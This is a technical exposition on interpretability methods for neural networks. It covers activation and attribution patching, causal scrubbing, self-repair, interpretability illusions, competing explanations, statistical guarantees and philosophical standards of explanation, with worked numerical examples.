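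If 70% of an algorithm's predictions are right, the algorithm could be roughly correct or seriously misleading. Pîslar and colleagues address this by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. In a network they trained to evaluate short logical expressions, a single algorithm explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination of two algorithms explained 75%.

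A hypothesis can also score perfectly without explaining how the network adds. The hypothesis that some combination of activations contains the total of all three numbers scored perfectly at every layer, including layers where the network had not yet added anything. Those activations contain all the information the network needs to find the total, so copying them from another input always produces that input's answer. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report how many inputs a more specific algorithm explains as well as how accurate it is.

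Geiger and colleagues had earlier applied the method to a harder task, in which a BERT model judged whether one sentence followed from another. The sentences contained combinations of words like "every", "some" and "not". Probes found information about the relation between two phrases at almost every location tested. Copying activations showed that only a few locations held this information in a form that affected the answer. On many examples, BERT's behaviour matched an algorithm that compares phrases and combines the results. A weaker network, which got 46% of the test questions right compared with BERT's 88%, matched the algorithm on far fewer examples.

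The researcher still has to think of the algorithm to test. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that someone who tests the wrong hypotheses may miss a structure that is there. Copied activations may also put a network in a state that no real input would produce. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found this problem with several common methods.

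### Making changes that should not matter

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network implies which activations can be swapped without changing the network's behaviour. The method tests the explanation by making many of these swaps and checking whether the behaviour stays the same.

In the addition example, suppose the hypothesis is that the chosen units represent only the sum of the first two numbers. That sum is 3 for both (1 + 2) + 3 and (0 + 3) + 8, so copying these units' activations from the second run into the first should leave the output at 6. If the units contributed the sum of all three numbers instead, the output would become 11, and the hypothesis would fail.

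Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues designed causal scrubbing to test hypotheses about every part of a model and how the parts combine (*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*). Redwood Research used the method to refine its accounts of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and how another model checks whether parentheses are balanced.

If the behaviour changes, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses. If it stays the same, the swapped differences did not matter for the inputs tested. But a hypothesis can also pass because it is vague. If someone claims only that each activation may depend on the entire input, the method can swap activations only between identical inputs, so nothing changes and the claim passes without explaining how the network adds.

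## When can a gradient stand in for an intervention?

Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for each activation the experimenter copies. This is practical for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. But Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion places to patch in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Their count treats each neuron at each position of a 1,024-token prompt as a separate place, where a token is a word or piece of a word.

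Attribution patching estimates all of these results together. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean input and save the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and save those activations too.
3. Run one backward pass on the corrupted input, which gives the slope of the output with respect to every activation.
4. For each activation, compute (clean value − corrupted value) × slope.

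If a part produces a list of numbers, as an attention head does, we do this for each number and add up the results.

Attribution patching can save a lot of compute. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and a backward pass, which take about as much compute as four runs. That is about 1/30,000 as much compute as patching each head separately.

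### The first term of a series

The formula comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point:

f(a + δ) = f(a) + f′(a) × δ + ½ × f″(a) × δ² + …

Activation patching replaces a corrupted activation a with its clean value a + δ and measures the change in the output f, which is f(a + δ) − f(a). Attribution patching estimates this change as f′(a) × δ, where f′(a) is the slope of the output at a. The estimate is exact when the output changes in a straight line between a and a + δ.

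In the loan network, the refuse logit minus the grant logit has a slope of 1.5 for unit A and −2 for unit B. Copying A = 2 from the rejected applicant's run into the successful applicant's run, where A = 0, gives an estimated change of 2 × 1.5 = 3. Replacing the successful applicant's B = 7 with the rejected applicant's B = 1 gives (−6) × (−2) = 12. Both estimates match the changes that patching produced.

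The estimate is wrong if we copy the debt instead. Unit A is off for the successful applicant, so the slope for debt is 2 per thousand dollars. If we raise the debt from 1,000 to 3,000 dollars, the estimated change is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true change is 5.5, because unit A switches on once the debt passes the monthly income of 2,000 dollars.

### Flat regions, large steps and cancelling effects

The error can be much larger. Suppose the output is a sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The corrupted run has x = −6 and the clean run has x = 6. The slope at −6 is about 0.0025, so the estimated change is 12 × 0.0025, or about 0.03. The output actually rises from about 0.0025 to 0.9975, a change of about 0.995.

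An attention head scores each word by comparing a list of numbers from that word (its key) with a list from the current position (the query), and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. When the weight is very close to 0 or 1, attention is saturated and the slope is almost zero. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a small weight α becomes large only when its score rises by about ln(1/α), which is about 6 for a weight of 0.0025.

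A large step can also make the estimate too high. At x = 0 the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25, so a step of 12 gives an estimate of 3, although the output can rise by only 0.5. Nanda compared the two methods on the Mary and John sentences in GPT-2 small. They agreed well for attention heads and most layer outputs, but poorly for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result, because replacing the whole total is a big change. They also disagreed about the first MLP (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately).

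Cancellation can also hide a component. Suppose a head raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by just 4%, the estimated total becomes 5 − 4.992 = 0.008, and the head seems not to matter.

### Repairing the estimate

To handle saturation, Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for keys and queries and uses slopes only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes for all keys and queries together. To handle cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect would leave the direct effect of 5.

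Another fix is to average the slopes at several points between the corrupted and clean activations, as Integrated Gradients does between a baseline and an input, and multiply by the distance between them. For the sigmoid, using the midpoints of four equal steps from −6 to 6 gives an estimated change of 0.96, close to the true 0.995. But this method needs a separate series of backward passes for each component.

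Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the error came mostly from the response of the rest of the network rather than from the function's curvature at the patched component. The curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, which was worse than leaving them uncorrected.

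Zhang and Wang's correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ × f″(a) × δ², computed for the whole downstream network. This requires differentiating the gradient again in the direction of the change, which takes an extra backward pass. For the sigmoid, the term is about 0.18 and raises the estimate from 0.03 to 0.21. That is still far too low, so they also offer a version that divides the change into smaller steps and corrects each one. With five steps, the estimate is 0.99.

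The table shows some of the results. The error is averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Slopes at ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
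| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for the expansion. The same can happen with a sigmoid. When its input goes from −2 to 6, attribution patching estimates a change of 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88, but adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 3.40. On the factual task, none of the repairs removed much of the error.

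Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score by dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first. For the sigmoid example from −6 to 6, the score is about 6, far above their recommended threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

By their count, a single correction takes two backward passes per attention head and prompt. Patching a head directly takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, so it seems the better way to check a head whose estimate is in doubt.

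*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) also uses real patches to correct the estimates for components that were not patched. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components are wrong in the same direction, so the method patches a small, representative sample and adds the median error to the unchecked estimates. The remaining runs patch the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

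A component's error also tends to recur across prompts. Zhang and colleagues learned these errors from earlier factual prompts and corrected for them, which reduced the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%. But the same approach increased the error by 52% for the Mary and John task on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Changing the backward pass

Other repairs use little compute because they change only the rules of backpropagation. *RelP* (2025) still multiplies the difference in activation by a slope, but it computes the slope with rules in the style of layer-wise relevance propagation, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains. In *RelP*'s tests, the resulting scores were closer to the effects of patching than those from ordinary gradients, especially for MLPs and the residual stream. Such rules made some saliency maps insensitive to the class, but researchers can check *RelP*'s scores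 against real patches.

GIM, the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), makes attention weights more even during the backward pass so that fewer effects cancel out. Zhang and Wang found that it estimated the effects of single components less accurately than ordinary attribution patching did on 12 of 13 tasks. They note that GIM was designed for a different task, finding the connections that make up a circuit.

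Ordinary attribution patching can also score the connections between components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy removed the connections with the lowest scores, and this simple procedure outperformed all existing automated methods for finding circuits.

### How often do the two methods agree?

Someone who wants to know which components matter most only needs to rank them correctly. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads that patching ranked highest. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which patching ranked 7th and attribution patching ranked 27th, because it underestimated the head's effect by a factor of 4.4. A single second-order correction moved the head up to 12th. Across the models and tasks for which Zhang and Wang compared full rankings, Kendall's rank correlation between them ranged from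 0.35 to 0.72.

Results can differ sharply between models even on the same task. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instructions, for instance by swapping "left" and "right" or replacing a word with a synonym, and compared the two methods layer by layer.

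| Robot model | Correlation of effect sizes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Attribution patching was an excellent substitute for patching on GR00T but nearly useless on π0.5, and testing it only on GR00T would not have revealed the failure. When the researchers reversed directions such as "left", attribution patching estimated effects close to zero in several of π0.5's layers, where patching found strong negative effects. Leaving out these reversals raised the rank correlation between the two methods only to 0.25.

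### Attribution scores that measure something else

A low correlation with patching does not always mean that a gradient has failed. *reward-lens* compares patching with each part's direct contribution to the model's output, which is not a gradient. It studies reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. A reward model's output is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final residual stream. Each layer adds to this stream, so researchers can calculate each part's direct contribution exactly.

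The study compared these direct contributions with the effects of patching for 64 parts, the attention and MLP blocks of 32 layers. The average rank correlation between the two measures was −0.256 for the model Skywork and −0.027 for the model ArmoRM. In Skywork's comparison of a more helpful and a less helpful answer, the last three MLPs had the largest direct contributions, 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91. The largest patching effects, 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09, came from three parts of the first two layers.

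The two methods disagree partly because they measure different things. An early layer can affect the output through every later layer, but a direct score omits these indirect effects. In the loan network, debt has no direct connection to the refuse logit, so its direct score would be 0, although its slope is 3. Attribution patching includes indirect effects, so these results are weak evidence about its accuracy. They also come from only one pair of answers for each of three qualities (helpfulness, correctness and safety). For correctness in Skywork, patching ranked middle layers first.

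Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with interventions on sparse-autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that splits a model's activations into features. They trained a small neural network as a probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones by the features active in GPT-2 small. They then scored 116 features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and slope times distance from a baseline.

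Each intervention increased a feature inside GPT-2, and its effect was the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But the sizes of their scores correlated only weakly with the sizes of the measured effects, at about 0.28 for SHAP and Integrated Gradients and about 0.20 for the third method. None reliably predicted whether increasing a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful".

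The comparison is somewhat indirect because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2's own output. The probe may rely on features that GPT-2 hardly uses when choosing between those two words. Still, the results show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they have found causes in the language model.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to test whether the scores identified the changed features. With a simpler, linear probe, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when the edit added an emotional clause. When the edit deleted the sentence's only emotional word, that rate fell to 52%, barely better than chance.

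### Choosing which interventions to run

Attribution patching is most reliable for small parts, such as single neurons or attention heads, when the clean and corrupted inputs differ only slightly. Kramár and colleagues advise using AtP\*'s correction for keys and queries, which feed straight into softmax. They are less confident in the method for whole layers, but a model usually has few enough layers to patch directly, unless the prompt is long and the researcher wants a result for every position.

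The π0.5 results are a good reason to compare some estimates with real patches in the model under study, even where conditions look favourable. A researcher can do this while looking for the most important components. Kramár and colleagues rank all components by the size of their estimates, then actually patch them, starting with the largest. On language models with up to 12 billion weights, this took fewer runs than the other search methods they tried. It worked only somewhat less well when the clean and corrupted prompts were unrelated pieces of text.

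The real patches reveal any component whose estimate was too high. A component whose estimate was far too low is a bigger problem, because it may never reach the top of the list. To look for these, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of the remaining components and compare the results for groups with and without each component. If the components' effects are roughly additive, this gives a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect, and more runs tighten the limit.

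## How can an intervention mislead?

An intervention shows exactly what a network does when one value changes. Researchers usually want to conclude more, for instance that a head caused the original answer or that a layer stores a fact. These conclusions need further assumptions, which can be wrong.

### When another part takes over

Ablation can make a real cause appear to have no effect, as with the two smoke detectors that were each enough to sound the siren. Philosophers call this overdetermination. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) also describes a related problem, preemption. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's breaks it first, Billy's rock has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed.

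Preemption is well documented in language models. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over when the name mover heads are removed, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with 7 billion weights. For 1,209 prompts about facts, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They expected the answer's logit to fall by at least the layer's direct effect (the amount the layer itself adds to the logit), because the replacement could also disrupt later layers.

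For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. When an attention layer was removed, a later one often raised the logit more than before. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without dropout.

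Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

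Part of the repair is simple arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which amplifies everything else. Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, the rescaling factor S/S′ is 1.02, and ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half of the expected drop of 0.5 disappears even though no other part has responded. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair.

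Layers also counteract each other when nobody intervenes. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The correction grows or shrinks with the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in such a model therefore also changes the next layer's correction.

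Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation still detects many important parts. Comparing each part's direct effect with the result of ablating it can reveal some of the parts that ablation misses. Mueller also recommends ablating the parts already found and checking whether new ones start to matter. He suggests activating normally inactive parts as well as removing active ones. Overdetermination is harder to find because it may require a search over groups of parts. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated overdetermination in large language models, where several causes of one effect often add up.

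### Causes of causes

A part can also matter to an explanation without having a measurable effect on the output, because dependence does not always carry through a chain of causes. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder.

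An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a small language model, traced how it continues numbered lists. The resulting circuit contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" with nothing leading into it, because the search kept only parts that affected the final answer. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for parts that affected that feature's activation. This revealed features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, followed by features that detect lists of numbers, and then ones that detect increasing sequences. Including every such local cause would make a circuit too large to read, so Mueller suggests prioritizing those that matter across varied data.

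### States that never occur naturally

Patching activations from one run into another can put a network in a state that no input would produce. Suppose a layer has two units and its natural states, which include (1, 0) and (0, 1), all lie within a circle of radius 1. Copying the first unit's activation from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues proved that copying single activations eventually produces unnatural states like this unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the units. In practice, such states also arise with methods that learn which combinations of activations match an algorithm's variables.

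When an intervention produces a combination of activations that never normally occurs, many conclusions still hold if the later layers do not respond to the difference. For example, if the rest of the network uses only the sign of a number, changing it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs with the other activations.

Other unnatural states switch on parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a layer of four activations, h1 to h4, that feeds three ReLU units:

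- unit 1: 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5
- unit 2: h2 − 0.5
- unit 3: h1 + h2 − h3 − h4

The network answers "A" if the three units' activations add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The natural states for A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Unit 3 is off for all four.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the average A state minus the average B state, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 stay off, but unit 3 has an activation of 0.5, so the network answers "A". The network never uses unit 3 for natural A states, so an experimenter who sees the expected answer may wrongly conclude that the added vector is how the network represents A. For the second B state, the same vector switches on unit 1, which does respond to a natural A state.

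Whether an unnatural state matters therefore depends on the claim being made. The experiment shows that adding the vector changes the answer to A, which may be enough for someone who only wants to control the network, but it is poor evidence about how the network normally recognises A.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the learned search that pulls patched states towards natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, a little of this pull made the patched states more natural without making the interventions less accurate. In simulated tasks, a version of the term also produced results that transferred better to new classes. The term does not guarantee that inactive units stay off.

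### Patching a single direction

A layer may represent a piece of information as a direction, a particular combination of its activations. Researchers can search for the direction that changes the output most reliably when they copy its value from one run to another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a search can find a direction that the network does not use.

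Their example is a network that outputs its input, x. Its three hidden units have activations x, 0 and x, and the output is (0 × first) + (2 × second) + (1 × third). The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because its activation is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from the third.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and copy information from its run on 5. Copying the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. We can also copy the sum of the first two units and leave their difference unchanged. This raises the sum from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each of those units and turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1). The output is again (2 × 2) + 1 = 5. The first unit supplied the information and the second affected the output, but neither unit does both in an ordinary run.

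Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small's processing of the Mary and John sentences. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that represents which name comes first. The MLP's outgoing weights turn 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on the output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

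| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction had a large effect even though copying the whole layer had a slightly negative one, and most of that large effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. They consider this direction a faithful representation, and further experiments on the heads that read it supported that interpretation.

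In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They note that the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, and interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of criticism by pointing out that several parts often share a signal, so a part that moves the preference halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

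Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. When they remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction in the small network, copying the remainder gives 1.8 instead of 5. This is because they leave the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, copying it gives 5. (Wu and colleagues mistakenly state that rescaling would make the loss larger.) But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so in this network it cannot distinguish the third unit's direction from the misleading one.

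The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because choosing different axes for the hidden layer would swap the roles of the two directions. They think it is real in GPT-2, where the change of axes would have to mix activations from different components. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also became an author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

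*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains in general terms why patching a part can have a larger effect than patching the whole. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching everything, so a part has a larger effect than the whole whenever the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the small network, the effects add up exactly. Copying the sum of the first two units raises the output by 4, copying their difference lowers it by 4, and copying the third unit raises it by 4, for a total increase of 4.

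A search that rewards larger effects tends to select such parts. For film reviews in the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when the researchers rewarded the search for matching the effect of the whole input rather than for producing the largest effect. A larger effect is not evidence of a better explanation, so reports of a learned direction should also give the effect of patching the whole state.

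### One explanation, several scores

The result of an intervention depends on the corrupted input and the type of ablation, as the Mary and John sentences and the loan network showed. Some types of ablation can reverse the sign of an effect. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model, where only the rescaling of the residual stream could compensate. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes raised the logit of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting that word. Replacing activations with their average can also give the network values that never occur naturally. For example, if a pair of activations always lies on a circle, its average can be the centre.

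Asiaee measured how much the strength of an intervention matters. The original network classified handwritten digits, and each explanation was a smaller version of it that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee swapped activations between two images in each network and recorded how often the two networks' predictions agreed.

| How the smaller network was made | About 10% of activations swapped | About 50% swapped |
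|---|---|---|
| Keeping the units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units with learned formulas | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeping random units | 95.4% | 52.1% |

The second column suggests that none of the three explanations describes the network well under large changes, although someone who saw only the first column could conclude that all three are excellent.

The choice of metric had no detectable effect when Asiaee swapped up to 20% of the activations. At 50%, one explanation scored 0.67 if the metric counted only changed predictions and 0.58 if it measured differences in the probabilities, a gap too large to be due to chance. Neither metric is wrong, but a researcher who tries several and reports only the best score will exaggerate how well the explanation fits.

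### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Some researchers use patching to find where a language model stores a fact, then edit the weights there to change the fact. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the places patching identifies are not the best places to edit. Edits can succeed even in weights where the fact does not seem to be stored.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to a small edit of the weights, so an edit can also work through a dormant pathway. In the small network, we can change the output for an input of 1 from 1 to 5 by raising the first unit's outgoing weight from 0 to 4. The edit works, but the original network never used that unit. (It also changes the output for other inputs, which an edit to a single fact should avoid.)

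Mueller raises another possible explanation, that patching misses redundant causes and so gives an incomplete list of places to edit. Both explanations could be true. Either way, a successful edit shows that changing the model at that location can alter the answer, but not that the unedited model relied on that location to produce it. Nor does a failed edit rule out that the model relied on the location.

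### Several explanations for one network

In the small network, the third unit and the sum of the first two units both behave as if they store x. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. More careful measurement would not show which is the real copy, because both pass the intervention test perfectly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched very small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for random networks. To see how this can happen, suppose a network adds three numbers, with one hidden unit for each number and an output that adds the units. We test three hypotheses about which two numbers it adds first by copying activations from a run on 4, 6 and 8 into a run on 1, 2 and 3.

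| Hypothesis | Units copied | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1 and 2 | (4 + 6) + 3 = 13 | 13 |
| Second and third | 2 and 3 | 1 + (6 + 8) = 15 | 15 |
| First and third | 1 and 3 | (4 + 8) + 2 = 14 | 14 |

All three hypotheses also pass for every other pair of inputs, although the network adds the numbers in a single step. Requiring each sum to occupy just one direction would not rule any of them out, because the sum of the first two units is already a single direction, and so are the other two sums.

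Copying only the second unit is more informative. The output becomes 1 + 6 + 3 = 10, so the second number is still available separately and the network has not yet merged it into a sum. *The Dead Salmons* recommends more targeted interventions of this kind when several causal explanations fit. All three hypotheses can still be called correct as summaries, since addition gives the same result in any order, but one perfect score does not show that the network adds the numbers in a particular order.

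The problem is worse if researchers can match an algorithm's variables to a network's activations in any way they like. Sutter and colleagues (2025) argue that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible matching can align any algorithm with a network. Suppose a network correctly adds two digits, a and b, and has different activations for every pair. Someone claims that it first computes d = a − b and then adds 2b. This algorithm always gives a + b, so its outputs match the network's.

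To test the claim, we run the network on 5 and 2, where d is 3, and replace d with its value for 7 and 1, which is 6. The algorithm predicts 6 + (2 × 2) = 10. An unrestricted matching can produce this output in three steps:

1. Work out from the activations that the input was 5 and 2.
2. Find the input with the new difference and the same b, which is 8 and 2.
3. Replace the activations with those for 8 and 2, so that the network outputs 10.

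The claim passes because of the matching, and the network might never compute a difference. The matching could also make other algorithms pass, provided that they give the right sums and that some activations produce each output they predict.

Allowing only simple matchings, such as directions, rules out the three steps above, which need something like a lookup table, but it does not guarantee a unique answer, as the three orders of addition show. Sutter and colleagues also found that even a linear matching sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and suggested that the matching may itself partly learn the task.

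Another remedy is to test the matching on new inputs. It should still work on them if it has found a variable the network uses, but not if it has memorised which activations belong to which input. Mueller recommends test data that differ in controlled ways from the data used to find the explanation. The comparison with scrambled networks that *The Dead Salmons* recommends can also help. For instance, scrambling only a single block tests whether the finding depends on what that block has learned.

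### Statistical guarantees

Even a well-chosen test covers only a sample of inputs and interventions. Researchers often check the score while an experiment runs and stop when it looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. Asiaee (2026) replaces them with intervals that remain valid no matter how often researchers check the score.

For scores between 0 and 1, a standard formula guarantees with 95% confidence that the average of n tests is within √(ln(40) / 2n) of the true average. For 2,000 tests, this margin is about 0.03. If the researcher wants to be able to stop testing at any time, a simple version of Asiaee's method widens the margin to 0.07.

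A second version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the true average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20, so the method rules out any value where the bets reach that multiple. When the scores vary little, the method rules out wrong values quickly. For circuits that complete the Mary and John sentences, the margin after 2,000 tests was only about 0.005.

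With this version, Asiaee needed 102 tests to establish that a circuit of 13 heads restores at least 90% of the behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simpler version. Asiaee also adapts the method so that researchers looking for failures can test suspicious interventions more often, if they give those results less weight in the average. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold for each circuit.

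These guarantees apply to a particular score, set of inputs and way of choosing interventions. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from showing that it captures the causal structure of interest, and the method does only the first. In the network that adds three numbers, enough tests would certify all three orders of addition at any threshold below 100%.

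## What would count as knowing why a model acted?

Asiaee's method can establish that a circuit restores at least 90% of a behaviour. Two people who accept that figure can still disagree about whether the circuit explains the behaviour, because they may expect different things from an explanation. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behaviour, although the company has all the models' weights.

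Philosophers have proposed several standards for explanations, and gradients do better by some of them than by others.

### What would have happened otherwise?

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that explaining an outcome means showing what it depended on. Someone who knows why the lender refused the loan can answer questions such as "What if the applicant had earned 1,500 dollars a month?" Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt this view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They hold that an explanation identifies the causes that made a difference, answers what-if questions and makes it possible, at least in principle, to control the outcome.

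By this standard, the rule that the network refuses anyone who owes more than about 2.7 times their monthly income is an excellent explanation. The input gradient is a partial explanation, because it is reliable only for small changes.

Woodward requires an explanation to cite a relationship that holds over a range of changes and shows how the outcome varies. Anyone with the weights can run the network on an income of 1,500 dollars and read off the answer, but a collection of such answers is not enough. The network's own arithmetic is such a relationship, so a person who could take it all in would have an explanation of every decision. Nobody can take in the arithmetic of 100 billion weights. Geiger and colleagues accordingly hold that a good explanation suits the goals and limitations of the people who use it.

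### Why this and not that?

A question about causes usually contains a comparison, even if nobody states it. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) discussed paresis, a brain disease that only people with untreated syphilis develop, and few of them do. Syphilis explains why Jones has paresis and Smith doesn't if only Jones had syphilis. If both had it, we need another cause. Jones's medical history is the same in both cases, but the right answer changes with the person we compare him to.

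The loan applicant owes 3,000 dollars and earns 1,000 a month. Here are three people to whom the network would have granted a loan:

| Compared with someone who… | What explains the different decisions |
|---|---|
| owes 2,000 and earns 1,000 | The applicant's higher debt |
| owes 3,000 and earns 2,000 | The applicant's lower income |
| owes 1,000 and earns 2,000 | Both, though changing either one would have been enough |

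We could also ask why this year's network refused a loan that last year's network would have granted. The applicant's data can't explain the difference, because it is the same for both networks. The explanation has to include a difference in the weights, and perhaps in the training examples that produced them. An input gradient of this year's network doesn't contain that information.

The comparison can also be with another output. Suppose an image network computes three logits from two features:

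- cat: (2 × pointed ears) + (3 × short muzzle)
- fox: 2 × pointed ears
- pug: 3 × short muzzle

The cat logit has a slope of 2 for the ears and 3 for the muzzle, which suggests that both features matter. To explain why the network answered "cat" rather than "fox", we need the slopes of the difference between those two logits. These are 0 for the ears and 3 for the muzzle, so the muzzle explains the answer. For "cat" rather than "pug", the slopes are 2 and 0, so the ears explain it. Using differences between logits requires us to pick a second class, and that choice specifies which question we are asking.

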